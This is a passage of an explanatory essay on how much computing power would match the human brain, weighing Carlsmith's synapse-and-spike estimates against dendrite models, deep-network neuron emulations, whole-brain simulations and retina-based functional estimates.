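Brain cells also signal to one another in ways that the standard picture omits. Some of these signals clearly affect what people do, but it is uncertain whether they would add much to an estimate of computing power that already covers spikes and learning. A signal that is slow, rare or shared by many cells should usually take less computation to simulate than one that passes quickly between two particular neurons.

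Neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators to influence whole groups of cells, and most of these act slowly. They include neuropeptides, larger molecules that spread through the fluid between cells. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, and the receptors they act on respond slowly. Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig call peptides "public announcements" because they pass from one population of neurons to another. A model that updated every neuron's response to neuromodulators ten times per second, at 10 FLOP per update, would need 1e13 FLOP/s. That equals Carlsmith's lowest budget but is only 1% of a budget of 1e15 FLOP/s.

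Glia, a class of non-neuronal brain cells, may matter more to the brain's computing than neuroscientists once thought. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes keep track of evidence that the fish's actions aren't working, then cause it to change its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond to nearby neurons within about 120 milliseconds. But there are only about as many glia as neurons, so if the average glial cell took as much computing power to model as the average neuron, including glia would only double the estimate for neurons alone. Glia and other non-neuronal cells also use only about 3% as much energy each as neurons do, which would be odd if they did most of the computing. However, an astrocyte may be in contact with around two million synapses, so modelling one could take more computing power than modelling a neuron.

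I think the case for omission is weakest for gap junctions, the channels that let electrical signals pass directly between neurons. They are fast and precise, and they respond continuously to the voltage on either side, so they can't be left out on the grounds that their signals are slow or shared. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, told Carlsmith that a program can treat a gap junction as a connection that it updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, one gap junction would need as much computation as a thousand chemical synapses that each receive one spike per second. If there were one gap junction for every hundred synapses (an invented ratio), gap junctions would need ten times as much computation as all the synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor.

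He found no strong reason to increase the budget to account for electric fields around active neurons, changes in blood flow, or less familiar ways that axons carry signals. Here too he relies mostly on what neuroscientists consider important, and he says he looked at these mechanisms only briefly.

### Charging for every millisecond

Counting time steps instead of spikes at the synapses changes the estimate more than any of these extras. Carlsmith's budget includes FLOPs for a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that instead used one FLOP per synapse every millisecond would need 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s (1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second). At 100 FLOP per synapse per step, it would need 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP/s.

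Some well-known estimates use time steps. AI Impacts reports Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a spiking neural network as 1e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that this figure doesn't seem to fit their usual method, since 1e15 synapses × 10 FLOP × 1,000 steps would be 1e19.

At Carlsmith's firing rates, a typical synapse receives no spike in at least 99.9% of one-millisecond steps. In the simple model, a program can skip these steps because they would only add zero. It can skip them even if something at the synapse is slowly fading, because it can calculate the fading when the next spike arrives. Programmers already skip steps this way. In a large simulation from 2009, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated the neurons at every step but updated a synapse only when a spike reached it.

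The saving would be smaller if a synapse's behavior between spikes depended on something less predictable, such as the changing voltage in the surrounding dendrite. Ordinary AI chips also can't easily skip zeros efficiently, so they might use many of their FLOP/s processing them. Carlsmith regards that as an engineering problem, which seems right for a question about how much computing power is enough in principle.

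A recent estimate from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics shows how much the rate matters. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, propose that neurons work in small, densely connected groups, which they model as spheres. They estimate the brain's maximum computing power as follows:

86 billion neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike × 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second = 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s

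The middle figure is roughly one FLOP for each of a neuron's synapses, so the calculation is almost the same as the one behind Carlsmith's lowest estimate, except for the firing rate. Ma and Guo divide one second by the refractory period, the 0.5 to 1 millisecond after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. This gives the highest physically possible rate, and they assign it to every neuron simultaneously. A neuron firing that fast uses all its synapses about once per millisecond, which is why the result is so close to the one for time steps. With 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same formula would give 8.6e12 to 8.6e14 FLOP/s.

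No brain could sustain such a rate. By Lennie's figures, an average of 13 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole body does. Ma and Guo cite Lennie's paper for the brain's power use for computing, but they don't use its firing rate. The busiest of their four example networks fired about 340 times per second. They present the result as a maximum, and it is not an estimate of what the brain normally does.

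Their headline figure of 6.24e18 FLOP/s comes from a separate calculation based on how much the brain could store. It assumes that neurons can use timing differences as small as 5e-44 seconds, the Planck time, although noise can shift real spikes by milliseconds. I don't think the resulting estimate is evidence about the brain at all.

### Why the range may be too high

Even the lower end of Carlsmith's range includes separate computation for every neuron, but the brain may not use neurons separately. In recordings from living brains, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often follows only about ten underlying variables. One explanation is that individual neurons are noisy, so the brain needs many of them to represent a quantity, such as the direction of an arm movement, that a computer could store as one number. If 1,000 neurons carried only ten variables, a program might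 need to track a hundred times fewer quantities.

The budget would not necessarily fall by a factor of a hundred, because working out how the ten variables change could be complicated. Neuroscientists also tend to give laboratory animals very simple tasks, and harder tasks might involve more variables. Still, Carlsmith thought the reduction could be very large, and with more time he would have investigated this topic first.

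The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. It had to use slow cells and little energy, and the instructions for building it had to fit in the genome, which can hold no more than about one gigabyte. Storing a single bit for each of 1e14 synapses would take 12,500 gigabytes, so the genome can't specify the brain's wiring synapse by synapse. Some of the brain's complexity may result from having to grow and organise itself. An engineer who understood what the brain was doing could copy a finished design, and might find much simpler ways to do the same work.

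The V100 chip shows how large the error could be. Counting its transistors gives an estimate of 2e19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers 1e14. Someone who didn't know how the transistors work together couldn't tell from the count that the chip has about 200,000 of them for every FLOP it performs per tick. Similarly, nobody knows how many spikes through synapses the brain needs for one useful step of calculation.

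We can't simply divide the brain estimate by 200,000, though. A synapse may do more than a transistor, and brains have smaller parts, such as ion channels and proteins, that might be a better match for transistors.

### Why the range may be too low

Some of the inputs could be wrong. Neurons could fire 10 times per second on average, or the brain could have more than 1e15 synapses. Carlsmith was surprised at how uncertain many basic facts about the brain are. Textbooks long gave the brain ten glia for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one.

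Some neurons also work on much finer timescales than a millisecond. Owls locate sounds by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, and neurons in their auditory system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds. If a million human neurons had to be simulated in 10-microsecond steps, at 13 FLOP per step, they would add only 1.3e12 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain had to be simulated this way, the simulation would take 1.3e17 FLOP/s, just above the top of the range.

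More seriously, simple models may leave out much of what neurons compute. Dendrites may process signals before they reach the cell body, and the molecular machinery at a synapse may follow a more complicated learning rule than any of those above. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crustaceans, stressed to Carlsmith that fast and slow processes in the nervous system constantly affect one another. If a program had to update the slow variables as often as the fast ones, the slow timescales would no longer save any computation. Some chemical interactions may also be easy for a cell but take a digital computer a great deal of computation to simulate.

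There are many ways the budget could be too low, but they aren't independent, which makes it less likely that at least one of them is real. If synapses do complicated chemistry that matters for tasks, dendrites probably do too, and if one simplification works, others are more likely to work. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a smaller budget stronger overall.

### How the experts divided

The experts Carlsmith interviewed disagreed about how much detail a model needs. Anthony Zador thought that simple models, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. He also expected glia to be unimportant for computing. Several others expected a model simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley to be enough. Two experts argued from evolution that early neurons probably did very simple things, that human neurons don't look very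 different, and that evolution is more likely to have recombined simple parts than to have made each one perform complex computation.

De Schutter drew the opposite conclusion from evolution, which he believed works by adding complexity. He thought many common simplifications are just conventions of the field, with no solid scientific basis. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the *C. elegans* worm, doubted that very simple neuron models would be enough, and preferred to start from the most demanding estimate while the question is open. Eric Jonas had heard no argument that convinced him there is a limit on how much information a neuron can store.

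Some people's views don't fully match either side. Kording was willing to allow only a factor of two for learning, but he also thought that neurons are highly non-linear and took much larger compute estimates seriously. He said that glia might double the compute required, but that existing estimates are probably wrong by so many orders of magnitude that this hardly matters.

Carlsmith's impression is that a substantial fraction, and perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists with an opinion on the subject would consider a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron more detailed than necessary. That would support an upper figure of 1e17 FLOP/s. But in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, participants favoured levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom estimate would require 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Neither group was a representative sample. People who attend such a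 workshop may be unusually interested in biological detail, and Carlsmith suspects that his own interviewees leaned towards lower figures.

The models that neuroscientists use don't settle the matter either. Simple models are popular, but they are also easier to run, fit to data and understand, so a researcher might choose one while believing the real neuron does much more. Several interviewees said that opinions on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training, or wanting their research to be important and tractable. De Schutter advised studying the detailed mechanisms first, since that may eventually show which ones a model can leave out.

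## Tests of how detailed a model of a neuron must be

The Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron takes about 90 times as much arithmetic as Izhikevich's, which in turn takes over 100 times as much as a threshold unit. An estimate for the whole brain therefore depends on which of these models is good enough. Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to replace the neurons in someone's brain with models and see whether the person could still do everything they could before. Researchers have instead compared models with single neurons, trained artificial networks to copy very detailed neuron models, and simulated whole nervous systems.

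### Predicting spikes

In a typical test, a researcher keeps a slice of brain tissue alive in a dish, attaches an electrode to one neuron, and injects a randomly fluctuating current while recording its spikes. The model receives the same current, and its score is the share of spikes that the model and the neuron produce at nearly the same moment.

Even an excellent model won't score 100%, because a neuron that receives the same current twice doesn't fire at exactly the same times. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the stimulus, measuring how closely the neuron's responses match each other, and dividing the model's score by that figure. Richard Naud and colleagues did this in 2014 for pyramidal cells, the most common neurons in the cortex. They injected current into both the cell body and the main dendrite. Their model had only two compartments, with two equations for each. It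 matched 50% of the spikes, or 72% after the correction. Carlsmith lists 17 results of this kind. In one from 2009, an even simpler model predicted about 60% of a pyramidal cell's spikes and 82% of the spikes of an interneuron, a cell that mostly signals to its neighbours.

Simple models do fairly well on this test, but the test leaves out much of what might make a neuron complicated. Most synapses are on the dendrites, so current injected into the cell body bypasses any processing in the dendrites. A slice also has almost none of the background activity of a living brain. Researchers can't yet record the full pattern of inputs that reaches a neuron in a living animal, or reproduce an arbitrary pattern in a dish. This matters because some effects in dendrites occur only when several neighbouring synapses are active at about the same time.

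A few studies have used living animals. In 2007, Dong Song and colleagues recorded spikes entering and leaving part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while rats did a memory task. Their model predicted the outgoing spikes millisecond by millisecond with about 95% accuracy. What that figure means depends heavily on how they scored it, because if a neuron fires five times per second, a model that always predicted silence would be right in 99.5% of milliseconds.

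It is also unclear how accurate a model needs to be. Many findings in neuroscience concern a neuron's firing rate, and a model could get the time of every spike slightly wrong and still perform tasks that depend only on rates. In other cases, such as the owl's hearing, precise timing clearly matters. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts. One reason is that when Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike in a large simulated network, the whole pattern of firing was different within half a second, yet real brains keep working despite noise that constantly shifts spikes. They therefore probably don't depend on the exact time of each one.

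A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model does the neuron's job. Carlsmith compares such a model to one that predicts the volume, common sounds and turn-taking of a conversation but can't produce a meaningful sentence. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus told him that a model of the visual system could have a good average score and still miss a tiger in the bushes. Ruling this out requires knowing what the neuron is for, which nobody knows for most of the brain.

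Researchers do know the function of some small circuits. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach muscles, and models without dendrites reproduce these rhythms well. In 2004, Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths in a three-cell version of this circuit, and found that very different combinations gave nearly the same rhythm. So a model of this circuit doesn't need to copy every detail of a particular animal. However, Eve Marder told Carlsmith that most models can't reproduce the circuit's smooth transitions between modes of operation.

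### What dendrites add

The main objection to simple models is that they treat dendrites as wires that pass signals to the cell body. Real dendrites can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living rats, dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as often while the animals explored. The researchers suggested that these spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. The brain would be unlikely to use so much energy on something useless.

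But dendritic processing may not take much arithmetic. Dario Amodei suggested that much of it amounts to adding up groups of inputs and applying a non-linear operation to each sum, such as one that gives zero until the sum passes a threshold. Because dendrites branch like a tree, each input belongs to one group, so there can't be more groups than inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP for each addition and a generous ten for each non-linear operation. Without dendrites, the model adds up all the inputs and applies one operation:

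1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

With dendrites, it divides the inputs into ten groups of 100, applies an operation to each group, adds up the ten results and applies a final operation:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The dendrites add only 11% to the original total. If every input had its own non-linear operation, those operations would add about 11,000 FLOP, or 11 times that total.

Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were sympathetic to this argument, and one was sceptical. Spikes that travel backwards through the dendrites could make the calculation more complicated. A bigger problem is that the argument is based on one FLOP for every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is based on counting only the spikes that arrive. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike per second, only one addition is needed per millisecond on average. A hundred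 groups, each with a ten-FLOP operation every millisecond, would then take 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the additions.

For 1e11 neurons, that comes to 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. With five groups per neuron, a number that Baccus recalled from the work of the neuroscientist Bartlett Mel, it would be 5e15 FLOP/s. A program might need even less computation if it updated a group only when a spike reached it. The tree argument therefore makes it less likely that dendrites require an enormous amount of computation, but it doesn't show that they require almost none.

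### A seven-layer network for one neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher estimate of the computing power needed comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They asked how large an artificial neural network must be to do what one neuron does. Since they couldn't control all the inputs to a real neuron, they used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. This model divides the dendrites into many compartments, each with its own voltage and up to 12 kinds of ion channel. They fed random spikes into the model's synapses and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes in each millisecond.

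They measured the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect network scores 1. As a check, they first copied a simple model neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with one hidden unit was enough to copy it with an AUC of 0.997.

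The detailed neuron was much harder to copy. Of the networks tested, only one with seven layers and 128 channels per layer fit it well. Its AUC was 0.991, and it explained about 95% of the variation in voltage. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which are common at synapses that excite the receiving neuron. The current through them depends on the local voltage, so the effect of a spike depends on activity at nearby synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at different times can interact. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units copied the reduced model just as well.

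Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network takes. The first layer combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in each of its 128 channels, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The other six layers need about 3.4 million more. The total, rounded up, is 10 million pairs of operations per millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron. At that rate, 1e11 neurons would need 2e21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

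Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because training may have missed a smaller network that works equally well. They released their data so that others could look for one.

They also suggested that a single neuron might be able to learn tasks that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. That would be strong evidence that simple models are missing something important, but Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Carlsmith points out that even if predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, the hurricane can't necessarily perform a supercomputer's tasks.

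### Smaller networks for the same neuron

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, copied the same simulated cell with a far smaller model. The seven-layer network must compute the neuron's state from a long record of past inputs. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron instead stores about 20 numbers that fade at different speeds, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. Every millisecond, a small network updates these numbers using their current values and the new input.

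The basic version matched the AUC of the seven-layer network with about 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights), while the network has about 10 million. Another version, Branch-ELM, first sums the inputs within each of 45 groups that represent stretches of dendrite, as in Amodei's argument. It needed 8,104 parameters.

Spieler and colleagues also trained two other models on the same data. One was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a standard type of network with a memory. The other was a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when its charge reaches a threshold. The table converts each model's size into computing power, at two FLOP per parameter per millisecond.

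| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6e6 | 2.6e17 |
| Branch-ELM, smallest version | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1e7 | 1.1e18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1.1e8 | 1.1e19 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5.3e8 | 5.3e19 |
| Seven-layer network | 10 million | 0.991 | 2e10 | 2e21 |

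The 8,104-parameter model reduces the estimate for the brain by a factor of more than 1,000, from 2e21 to 1.6e18 FLOP/s. The simulated neuron was the same throughout, so the original figure depended more on the type of network than on the neuron.

The new figure is still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but it is probably also too high. About 4,500 of the 8,104 parameters are synaptic weights, which a program needs only when a spike arrives. If it skipped them the rest of the time, the total would fall to about 7e17. The calculation also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, but 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum, and those are mostly tiny cells with only a handful of inputs. If only the other 20% needed a Branch-ELM model, the total would fall further to about 1.4e17, close to the top of the range. These totals all exclude the computation needed for learning.

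The required AUC of 0.991 is also somewhat arbitrary, because Spieler and colleagues took it from the earlier study rather than from evidence about what the brain's tasks require. The integrate-and-fire neuron scores well below that, but nobody knows whether a brain made of such neurons would be worse at writing software.

### What a good score can hide

AUC can also make a model look better than it is, because most milliseconds contain no spike. If a neuron fires once per second and a model wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, the model will produce about two false spikes for every real one.

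Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a pyramidal cell in the hippocampus of an animal running around a circular track, with 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs. A simple two-layer model explained 96% of the variation in the cell's voltage, about as much as a deep network did. But it made its largest errors when the voltage was close to the firing threshold, because it missed small, brief jumps caused by spikes in the dendrites. These jumps contributed little to the total variation but strongly influenced when the cell fired. A measure of the same type as AUC didn't detect the difference they made.

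A simple model might get a cell's voltage right nearly all the time and still get the timing of many spikes wrong. This error would be serious for tasks that depend on precise timing, and perhaps minor for tasks that depend on firing rates. Kim and colleagues did better by giving the parts of their model internal dynamics, which let those parts respond briefly to a steady input. This suggests that a model may need a different kind of calculation more than it needs a bigger network.

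The cells in these studies were themselves simulated, and the simulations may not be accurate. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed models with recordings from three types of inhibitory neuron in the human cortex. The detailed models' spike counts were off by 35 to 50%. A fast network trained to copy these models produced spike counts that differed from theirs by only 12 to 19%, so it matched the models better than the models matched the cells. Some of the mismatch with the cells isn't due to model error, because each cell was recorded only once or twice and the same cell can respond differently each time. Still, extra computation used to copy a detailed model almost perfectly may go into reproducing its mistakes.

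Real human neurons could also be more complicated than the simulated rat cell. According to the review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested had lower AUC scores at copying a human pyramidal cell than at copying the corresponding rat cell. The human cell has larger, more branched dendrites, and its NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. The review doesn't estimate how much more computing power the human cell would take. If it took ten times as much as the rat cell, the Branch-ELM figure would rise to 1.6e19 FLOP/s.

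### Whether complicated neurons are useful

A neuron's complexity could make it hard to copy without making it more useful. One way to investigate this is to build networks from simple and complicated units and compare their task performance. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, did this with ELM neurons, varying the number of neurons and the complexity of each one while keeping the total number of parameters fixed. The two tasks were adding two spoken digits and predicting the next character in text from Wikipedia.

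Networks of very simple neurons did poorly, as did networks with only a few complicated ones. Networks between these extremes did best. For text prediction, quadrupling the budget changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. An intermediate design was also best when the researchers fixed the number of FLOPs instead.

This is some evidence that the complexity of real neurons is useful. But performance also improved when the researchers added neurons without making them more complicated. A program may therefore be able to use a larger number of simpler neurons instead of copying the brain neuron by neuron. These networks had at most a few thousand neurons, so it is unclear how far the result applies to a brain.

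Sometimes a program can reproduce what a neuron computes without simulating its mechanisms. Locusts jump away from approaching objects with the help of a neuron whose dendrites and cell body seem to take logarithms, add and multiply. Simulating the channels and voltages that produce these results would take a lot of computation, but a computer can do the same arithmetic directly in a few operations.

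### Simulating whole brains

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for simulating the whole brain depend on the level of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures, among others:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 1e18 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 1e25 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

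These figures are very rough. Each estimates the computing power needed to simulate the brain at a given level of detail, whether or not the brain's tasks require that much detail. A single researcher's estimates can differ just as widely. Henry Markram, who led large brain simulation projects, has given a figure of 1e18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4e29 FLOP/s for one that tracks the brain's molecules.

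Since then, simulations have become much larger. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe simulations on large clusters of graphics processors that used simplified neurons and approached the scale of the human brain. A single processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. For mammals, they say the main hardware limits are memory and the speed of the connections between chips, and no longer operations per second.

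At one byte per synapse, the weights of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses take up about 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Holding them would take 1,250 to 12,500 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each processor could perform 1e14 FLOP/s, like the V100, together they would provide about 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. A cluster with enough memory for the synapses would therefore have at least as much arithmetic capacity as the top of Carlsmith's range. The chips would also have to exchange spikes quickly enough to keep up with the brain.

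### What a running simulation proves

Running a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain shows how much computing such a simulation takes, but not whether it can do what a brain does. A simulation with random synaptic weights won't write software, yet it performs about the same amount of arithmetic as one with weights from a skilled programmer's brain, provided that the neurons fire at similar rates.

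The worm *C. elegans*, which still had no lifelike simulation in 2020, is the clearest example. Even if each of its 302 neurons needed the seven-layer network, simulating them all would take about 6e12 FLOP/s, or 6% of what one V100 can do. With Branch-ELM neurons, it would take about 5e9 FLOP/s. Models have improved since 2020 but still don't reproduce everything the animals can do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some worm models, placed in a simulated body, now reproduce specific behaviours, and that models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits.

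Modellers mostly lack data. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strong the connections are or how each cell responds to its inputs. Recordings of activity help, but many different combinations of connection strengths and cell responses can fit the same recordings. To tell them apart, researchers have to interfere with the brain, for instance by stimulating one neuron and measuring the effect on another. They also have no complete record to compare a simulation with. As of 2025, no method had captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

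Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain. A simulation is enough to match the brain's task performance, as long as it also works in new situations. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. A neuron model trained only on random inputs or injected currents could fail similarly on the inputs that occur during a real task.

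They recommend collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, and using it to find out which details matter. If a simulated worm behaved like the real one, researchers could replace its detailed neuron models with simpler ones and see when the behaviour stopped matching. This would directly test how detailed a model of a worm's neurons must be, though models of human neurons might need more detail.

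## Estimates from artificial systems that do what part of the brain does

Nobody knows how detailed a model of a neuron has to be, but this may not matter for some parts of the brain, because machines can already do roughly the same job. The functional method estimates the computing power needed for the whole brain by dividing the FLOP/s such a machine uses by the fraction of the brain whose job it does. If a program did the job of 1% of the brain on 1e10 FLOP/s, and every other 1% needed as much, 1e12 FLOP/s would be enough for the whole brain.

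The method works without a theory of neurons, but it requires knowing what a part of the brain is for and whether the machine does all of it. Both are very uncertain, which is the main reason Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than those based on synapses and spikes.

### Moravec's retina

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through other neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treated each of these million fibres as reporting either an edge (a difference in brightness across a small patch of the image) or motion (a difference over time). In his experience, robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion, and the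 retina seems to process about ten images per second. That gives:

1e6 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need about 1e14 instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

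Moravec's estimate allows each of the brain's 1e11 neurons only 1,000 instructions per second. He thought that was probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Ten images per second may be too low. People can't tell separate images apart at higher rates, but they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 times per second, and using 50 would multiply the estimate by five. A bigger problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected flash didn't come, and adjust to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* describes a model of the mouse retina's output in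 which the patterns that best excited a cell were often more complicated than a spot with a contrasting surround. Mouse and human retinas are very different, so we can't use this result to work out how much computation Moravec left out.

An artificial retina that restored normal sight would show how much computing power is enough to do what the retina does, but nobody has built one. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the obstacle is connecting a device to the right fibres of the optic nerve, not a lack of computing power.

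### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict when individual ganglion cells will fire. Estimates based on these networks are far higher than Moravec's. Carlsmith examined two of the networks.

In 2019, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamander retinas responding to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the recordings, which left little room for improvement because the cells' own reliability was about 0.8. The network takes about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's activity. Predicting more cells adds little computation, because they share every layer except the last. For 2,500 cells the total is 2.24e10 FLOP/s, or about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would need 1e13 FLOP/s.

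In 2017, Eleanor Batty and colleagues built a two-layer network that captured about 80% of the explainable variation in data from primate cells. It takes about 1e5 FLOP for each 0.83-millisecond step, or roughly 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how many cells could share this network, so he allowed one network per cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina.

These two figures are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference between performing a task and reproducing a cell's spikes. A robot can use any method that finds the edge of a table, but a network that predicts spikes must reproduce how one particular cell responds to that edge, including details of timing that may make no difference to what the animal sees.

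The size of the networks also reflects choices that have little to do with the retina. In Batty's network, about 90% of the arithmetic goes into feeding a patch of 31 × 31 pixels to the first layer, so a larger patch would raise the estimate almost in proportion. The estimate from Maheswaranathan's network depends almost entirely on how many cells share the early layers. If every cell had its own copy of those layers, the estimate for the retina would rise from 1e13 to 2e16 FLOP/s without any improvement in the predictions.

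EfficientNet-B2, a program that identifies objects in photographs, gives another reason to think these networks use more computation than the retina's job requires. It must first do some of the retina's work, such as finding edges. It takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, 60 times as many as Maheswaranathan's network, which takes in 50 × 50 black-and-white pixels. Yet it needs only about 1e10 FLOP/s to process ten images per second, roughly half as much as Maheswaranathan's network.

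The spike-predicting networks could also be too small. Their training covered a narrow range of scenes, and they don't adapt to changing light or reproduce the way neighbouring cells fire together. But Carlsmith would be surprised if including the functions Moravec left out multiplied the computation by 10,000 or more.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The answer also depends on what "100,000 times as large" should measure. Carlsmith compares several possibilities:

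| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 1e9 | From Maheswaranathan's 1e13 | From Batty's 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

For any one retina model, the choice of whether to scale up to the whole brain by size, neurons or synapses can change the result by a factor of 1,000. Some of this comes from disagreement about the retina itself. Moravec put its weight at 0.02 grams, while Rahul Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4 grams. The number of neurons depends on whether you include the light-sensitive cells, which are most of the total. Moravec preferred to scale by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed.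 Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain are too different for that and preferred to count neurons. Synapses would be the natural choice if the computation goes into spikes through synapses, but the estimate that the retina has about a billion synapses comes from Sarpeshkar, and Carlsmith couldn't find his source.

The rest of the brain may also need more computing power per neuron or per gram than the retina does. The retina probably learns less, and it has fewer connections and feedback loops. Moravec argued instead that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision is so important. Several retina experts were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, and Meister did not see the retina as particularly simplistic compared with other circuits.

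The spike-predicting networks therefore imply 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain, mostly above the range of 1e13 to 1e17 estimated from synapses and spikes. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that the synapse-and-spike range is too low. Even that may overstate the evidence, since the same network can yield estimates that differ by a factor of 2,000.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

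The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, is much larger than the retina and processes what we see in more complicated ways. Image classifiers appear to do some of the same work. Units in their early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues predicted the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys using a network trained only to label photographs. The network accounted for 51.6% of the variation that the images could explain, slightly more than a network trained on the neurons' activity did.

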